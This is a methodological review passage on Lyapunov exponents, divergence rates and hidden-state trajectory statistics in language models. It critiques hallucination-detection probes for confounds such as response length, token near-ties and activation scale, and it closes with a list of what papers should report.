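A divergence rate that is well defined, repeatable and clearly different from its null is enough to describe the dynamics, for example to report that small gaps in a loop grow by 10 percent per pass. To claim that the rate predicts wrong answers, a researcher also needs results on new questions and a comparison with predictors that are easier to compute, such as the model's own confidence. A claim that instability *causes* wrong answers requires an intervention that changes the instability.

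### A probe trained to lose confidence

The Lyapunov Probe of Luan and colleagues is a tool for prediction. It takes a model's hidden states at three layers, together with a number $\delta$ that gives the size of a disturbance, and returns a confidence $V$ between 0 and 1 that the model can answer correctly. To create disturbed examples, the researchers swapped words, inserted random tokens or added noise to the hidden states. The training loss is

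$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial \delta}\right)\right].$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions on undisturbed questions, and the second penalizes confidence that rises with $\delta$. Here $\lambda$ is a weight, not a Lyapunov exponent.

After training, the probe's average confidence fell steadily as the disturbance $\delta$ grew, from 0.80 to 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B, while the confidence of ordinary probes moved up and down. Luan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probe has captured stability. But they trained it to behave this way, and because $\delta$ is one of its inputs, it can produce this pattern by lowering its output whenever $\delta$ is large, regardless of the hidden states. A more informative test would remove $\delta$ from the inputs and check whether confidence falls faster on questions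 the model gets wrong.

The team tested four language models on four question sets, using 80 percent of each set to train the probes. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the share of positive cases, so scores on different question sets aren't directly comparable. The table gives the results for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

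| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 63.8 | 70.7 | 49.8 | 40.0 |
| Ordinary probe | 76.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 63.3 |
| Lyapunov Probe | 83.1 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 65.5 |
| Without the confidence penalty | 78.1 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 62.5 |
| Without disturbed examples | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| With one layer instead of three | 77.3 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 60.5 |

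The method performs best on TriviaQA. Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, the average gain over an ordinary probe is 2.3 points, although the paper reports an average improvement of 6.2 percent. The gain is below one point in nine of the 16, including one where it is negative. Falcon-7B scored 25.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, about what a random ranking would score if the model were guessing.

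The ablations, which removed one component at a time, raise doubts about the stability interpretation. The confidence penalty adds 3 to 5 points. But in three of the four models, the probe does about as well without any disturbed examples, so its performance there can't depend much on how hidden states respond to disturbance. The penalty may just act as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a network from overfitting its training data. One could test this by replacing $\delta$ with random numbers during training and checking whether the gain remains.

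Luan and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets. These probes scored 5 to 21 points lower than probes trained on those sets, but still well above what average token probability scored. The researchers didn't run the same test with an ordinary probe, so the results can't show that stability carries over to new questions better than other information in the hidden states.

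### Detectors based on change between layers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, built a hallucination detector from the updates that layers add to the residual stream. They measure how far a token's update points towards the vector of each token in the context, turn these values into a distribution with a softmax, and compare it with the token's attention over the same context. A close match suggests that the update mostly passes on what attention retrieved, and a mismatch suggests that the MLP contributed more. The detector is a small network that takes the average mismatch at each layer as input.

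AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. On three models and four data sets, the probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84. In all 12 comparisons, it was 0.02 to 0.16 higher than the better of perplexity and length-normalized entropy, two measures of the model's output uncertainty. SAPLMA, an older classifier that uses the hidden states directly, did better than the probe on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

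The detector may partly measure the size of the updates. If an update's projections onto two context tokens are 1 and 2, the softmax gives them shares of 27 and 73 percent. Doubling the update's length without changing its direction gives 12 and 88 percent. In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores with a uniform distribution, so the detector's score depended only on how evenly the projections were spread. The detector still reached 0.77 to 0.80 on Gemma-2, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full method. Rescaling every update to the same length before the softmax would show how much of this performance comes from direction.

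The probe's score also depends on the kind of token. Zhang and colleagues applied the probe to single tokens in a wrong answer. It scored "The" at 0.98 and the full stop at 0.99 for correctness, but "Vietnam", the actual error, at 0.19. An average over the answer therefore depends on its mix of common and informative words.

*D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that needs no training. It combines the spread of the tokens' vectors within each layer with the distance that the average vector of high-attention tokens moves between layers. Hallucinated answers tended to score lower on both measures. For a distilled Llama model, the score's AUROC on TheoremQA was 0.668, compared with 0.549 for output entropy. On the mathematics set GSM8K, however, the two were practically equal, at 0.653 and 0.652.

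Both parts of the score use plain distances, so doubling every activation vector would double them. They also depend on response length. If a response has $T$ tokens with independent vectors, the average distance from their mean is proportional to $\sqrt{1-1/T}$, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.97 for 20. The average vector moves less between layers in longer responses, because the tokens' random movements cancel out. Longer responses therefore raise one part of the score and lower the other, and the net effect depends on the data set.

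Measuring change in the hidden states doesn't always work better than measuring output uncertainty. In one group of seven comparisons in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, the paper's score had a higher AUROC than output entropy in two, tied in one and was lower in four.

### Does the statistic add anything?

The direct test of whether a new statistic adds information beyond simpler measures is to train one classifier on entropy, answer length, token position and activation norm, train a second on the same inputs plus the statistic, and compare them on new questions. Comparing a detector with entropy alone isn't enough, because the detector could outperform entropy by combining it with answer length, or do worse and still contain information that entropy lacks. The main comparisons in Luan et al., Zhang et al. and Ding et al. don't include the direct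 test, so it is unknown how much of their gains would remain after controlling for the simpler measures.

Response length alone can be a strong predictor of hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that it often matched or outperformed more sophisticated detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier using only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two features of the question raised the AUROC to only 0.858.

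Some detectors pass a length check. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a probe on one model's hidden states to judge whether a response is supported by its source documents. Its AUROC was 0.894 overall and 0.881 when it compared only responses of similar length, while length alone scored 0.664. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector that uses internal states beat an external judge in every quarter of the length range. It was also ahead on the longest tenth of responses, but that group had only 31 responses, too few to be sure of the lead.

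The length of a trajectory can even reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) studies directness, the straight-line distance between a trajectory's first and last points divided by the length of its path. In a random walk of $T$ steps, the straight-line distance grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the path length like $T$, so directness falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$. A walk of 400 steps is half as direct as one of 100, although both follow the same rule. Harder problems produce longer answers, so their trajectories look less direct even if nothing else differs.

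The study compared six reasoning models with matched ordinary models on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Before correcting for answer length, harder problems had less direct trajectories. Gjølbye and colleagues then fitted directness to the logarithm of answer length and correlated the residuals with difficulty. For the typical reasoning model, the correlation became positive in all three subjects. In programming, the median correlation was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for ordinary ones, but in logic the medians were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.24. Because a linear fit to log length does not correct exactly for length in a random walk, the team also tried other formulas and compared answers of matched length.

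Another solution is to measure the same number of tokens in every answer. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) predicted whether an answer would be correct from the geometry of its first 64 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in three models. The researchers chose the classifier in advance and never used the same question for both training and testing. Because the window is fixed, answer length can't explain the result. The next alternative explanation to test would be output entropy over the same 64 tokens.

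*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) is a good example of testing for added value, though it predicts people's reading times instead of model errors. It extrapolates the path of the hidden states and measures how far the next state is from the extrapolation. This distance improved predictions of reading time even after the analysis accounted for word frequency and surprisal, which is high when the model gives a word low probability. In this case, the trajectory contained information about reading time that the output probability did not.

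By contrast, some numbers with a dynamical name are uncertainty measures by construction. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, derive a maximum useful length for reasoning from a Lyapunov exponent. To apply the theory, they estimate the exponent as

$$\hat\lambda_t = \beta + \alpha \times (\text{mean attention entropy}),$$

where attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. With a positive $\alpha$, this formula ranks all steps exactly as attention entropy does, so it can't be a better predictor. Their system, Halo, adds up the estimates, and when the total passes a threshold it summarizes the reasoning and restarts from the summary. It succeeded on 76.4 percent of tasks in a long-context benchmark. That result supports summarizing and restarting, but to support the exponent, Halo would have to beat a version that restarts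 equally often at random times.

### When divergence restates uncertainty

Near ties between the two leading tokens, which can explain the jump-like divergence between two runs, are a form of output uncertainty. Let $h$ be the final hidden vector and $w_a$ and $w_b$ the output vectors of the two leading tokens. The gap between their logits is $\Delta = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$. Under greedy decoding, a disturbance $\delta h$ makes the second token overtake the first when

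$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot \delta h > \Delta.$$

The first-divergence time therefore partly measures how often the model's top two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the same disturbance shifts the gap between them by 0.01 in two models. If gaps smaller than that occur once in 200 tokens in one model and once in 2,000 in the other, the first model's runs will diverge about ten times sooner. Jaca and colleagues would have to call the first model more chaotic, although neither amplifies the disturbance.

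Researchers can check whether runs diverge because of near ties or because the disturbance grows. They can record the gap between the top two candidate tokens' scores at every token of the undisturbed run, then measure how much the disturbance shifts that gap over the first few tokens. If the shift stays the same size, the runs should diverge at about the first gap smaller than the shift. If they consistently diverge earlier, that would suggest the disturbance grows.

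A model's uncertainty about the next token also affects valid exponents. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* studies the soft-token map, which feeds the model the probability-weighted average of its predicted token embeddings. At low temperature $T$, the paper gives the sensitivity of the output step as roughly $C e^{-\Delta/T}/T$, where $\Delta$ is the logit gap between the competing tokens and $C$ depends on their embeddings. At a temperature of 0.25, narrowing the gap from 2 to 1 raises this sensitivity about 55-fold.

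### Which part of the loop stretches the gap

Jones measured how much of the growth in the soft-token map comes from this competition between tokens. A small change $\delta x$ in the input first changes the network's final hidden vector by $\delta h$, then the averaged embedding $F$ by $\delta F$. The relative growth over one step is the product of two factors:

$$g_{\text{net}} = \frac{|\delta h|/|h|}{|\delta x|/|x|}, \qquad g_{\text{read}} = \frac{|\delta F|/|F|}{|\delta h|/|h|}.$$

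The network factor describes the transformer's layers, and the readout factor describes the step that turns the hidden vector into probabilities and then into an average. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones compared 331 chaotic settings with almost unsteered settings at the same temperatures. The logarithm of the readout factor was 2.58 higher per step in the chaotic settings, so the readout stretched gaps about 13 times as much. The network factor hardly differed (−0.07, 95 percent interval −0.23 to 0.12). Next-token entropy was also higher in the chaotic settings than in periodic ones.

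This comparison alone can't establish a cause, because chaotic and unsteered loops visit different states. Jones therefore evaluated the steered and unsteered models at the same recorded states and swapped their readouts and networks. In 14 chaotic settings, using the steered readout with the unsteered network raised growth by 0.81 per step, while using the steered network with the unsteered readout lowered it by 0.49.

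In another experiment, Jones added a bias directly to the logits and left the network unsteered. This made 3.5 percent of settings chaotic, compared with 6.2 percent on the grid with ordinary steering. Most of the chaotic settings were at temperatures above about 1.26, where the network itself can stretch gaps. Below that temperature, only 0.6 percent were chaotic, so competition between tokens rarely causes chaos unless the network also stretches gaps.

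These experiments explain much of how steering raises the exponent in this small model. Steering mostly makes more tokens compete, and the change in the network's own stretching matters less. Someone who saw only the higher exponent might have attributed it to a change in the model's reasoning. The explanation may not hold in larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the steered readout added only 0.23 per step, with an interval that includes zero. Jones also cautions that the split into two factors is a convention and that the results don't single out entropy as the cause.

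### Limiting how far back attention can reach

Jaca and colleagues also ran an intervention in which each token could attend only to the most recent $w$ tokens. They perturbed the prompt slightly and recorded when the original and perturbed runs first differed. With a window of one token, the runs never diverged. With very small windows they diverged almost immediately, and with intermediate windows they stayed identical to the end. With large windows they diverged, but later than with very small windows. Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth of the perturbation.

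The experiment is causal evidence that a disturbance in the prompt reaches later tokens only through attention. This also follows from the architecture, since attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The experiment doesn't show that the disturbance *grows* on the way, because a disturbance that stayed the same size could also change the output the next time the top candidate tokens are nearly tied.

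Chaos isn't needed to explain the stable intermediate windows either. In each layer, information can move forward by at most $w-1$ tokens. If the limit applies in all 28 layers, a disturbance in the prompt can affect at most the next $28(w-1)$ tokens, or 420 for a window of 16. If no generated token has changed by then, the two runs are identical from that point on. With a larger window, the disturbance can affect more tokens, so it is more likely to reach a near tie between candidate tokens and change which one is chosen.

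Changing the window also changes the text the model writes, and therefore how often near ties occur. A more specific intervention would keep full attention and feed both runs the same text, so the disturbance could spread without changing any tokens. If attention amplifies the disturbance, the difference between the cached vectors should grow from token to token. Researchers could then copy the undisturbed vectors into the disturbed run at chosen layers to find where the growth occurs.

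### Using the numbers only for comparison

Jaca and colleagues have a reasonable defence against much of this criticism. They treat exponents and dimensions as "comparative and diagnostic tools" for layers, decoding methods and representations, not as precise invariants, which are properties of a system that don't depend on how they are measured. Gait researchers have shown that a biased divergence rate can be useful for comparison or diagnosis.

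The bias cancels only if it is the same on both sides of a comparison. Differing text lengths can cause a reversal like the one Gjølbye and colleagues found, and the wording must match too. Jaca and colleagues' comparison of two layers in a single run meets both conditions, but their comparison of greedy and sampled decoding doesn't, because the texts differ. Running one fixed text through two models solves this problem, but it measures how the models process a given text, so a claim about how they generate text needs a separate test.

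Even with fixed settings, the number has to be repeatable. If $r$ is the correlation between values from two single prompts across a set of models, averaging over $k$ similar prompts raises it to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

If the statistic's values across models correlate at $r = 0.3$ between two prompts, a ranking of models from one prompt would be mostly noise. Averages over ten prompts would correlate at 0.81 with averages over another ten. A paper that compares models therefore has to report how much the statistic varies between prompts.

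A different objection is that the sensitivity of a model's outputs reveals little about its cognition, even when the comparison is fair. Physicists often study simple rules that produce complicated motion, so the interesting structure appears in the motion. A language model's rule is itself very complicated, and most of what we want to understand may be inside it. A lookup table that stored the model's next-token probabilities for every possible context would do no reasoning, yet small changes to a prompt would affect its text exactly as they affect the model's.

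The objection is weaker for models that do much of their computation over many steps, such as reasoning models and looped transformers. It also applies less to statistics computed from activations, which a lookup table doesn't have. But even in these cases, a growth rate measures only how fast differences spread, while an explanation must also identify what information the model uses and how. The forum post *simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics*, which proposed Lyapunov exponents and attractors for generated text, acknowledges that a term like "attractor landscape" solves nothing without a mathematical theory and effective algorithms.

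### What to report

A paper that offers one of these statistics as evidence about a language model should report:

1. Whether the claim is a description, a prediction or an explanation.
2. The state, time axis, distance measure, perturbation size, number of steps and number format.
3. The null comparison, and why it suits the claim.
4. The lengths of the texts, and the result when all texts have the same length.
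5. The variation between prompts and between repeated runs.
6. For a divergence time, the gaps between the top two logits and how far the perturbation shifted them.
7. For a prediction, the score on new questions from entropy, length, token position and activation norm together, with and without the new statistic.
8. For an explanation, an intervention on the proposed cause, and a control intervention that disrupts the model about as much but leaves that cause unchanged.
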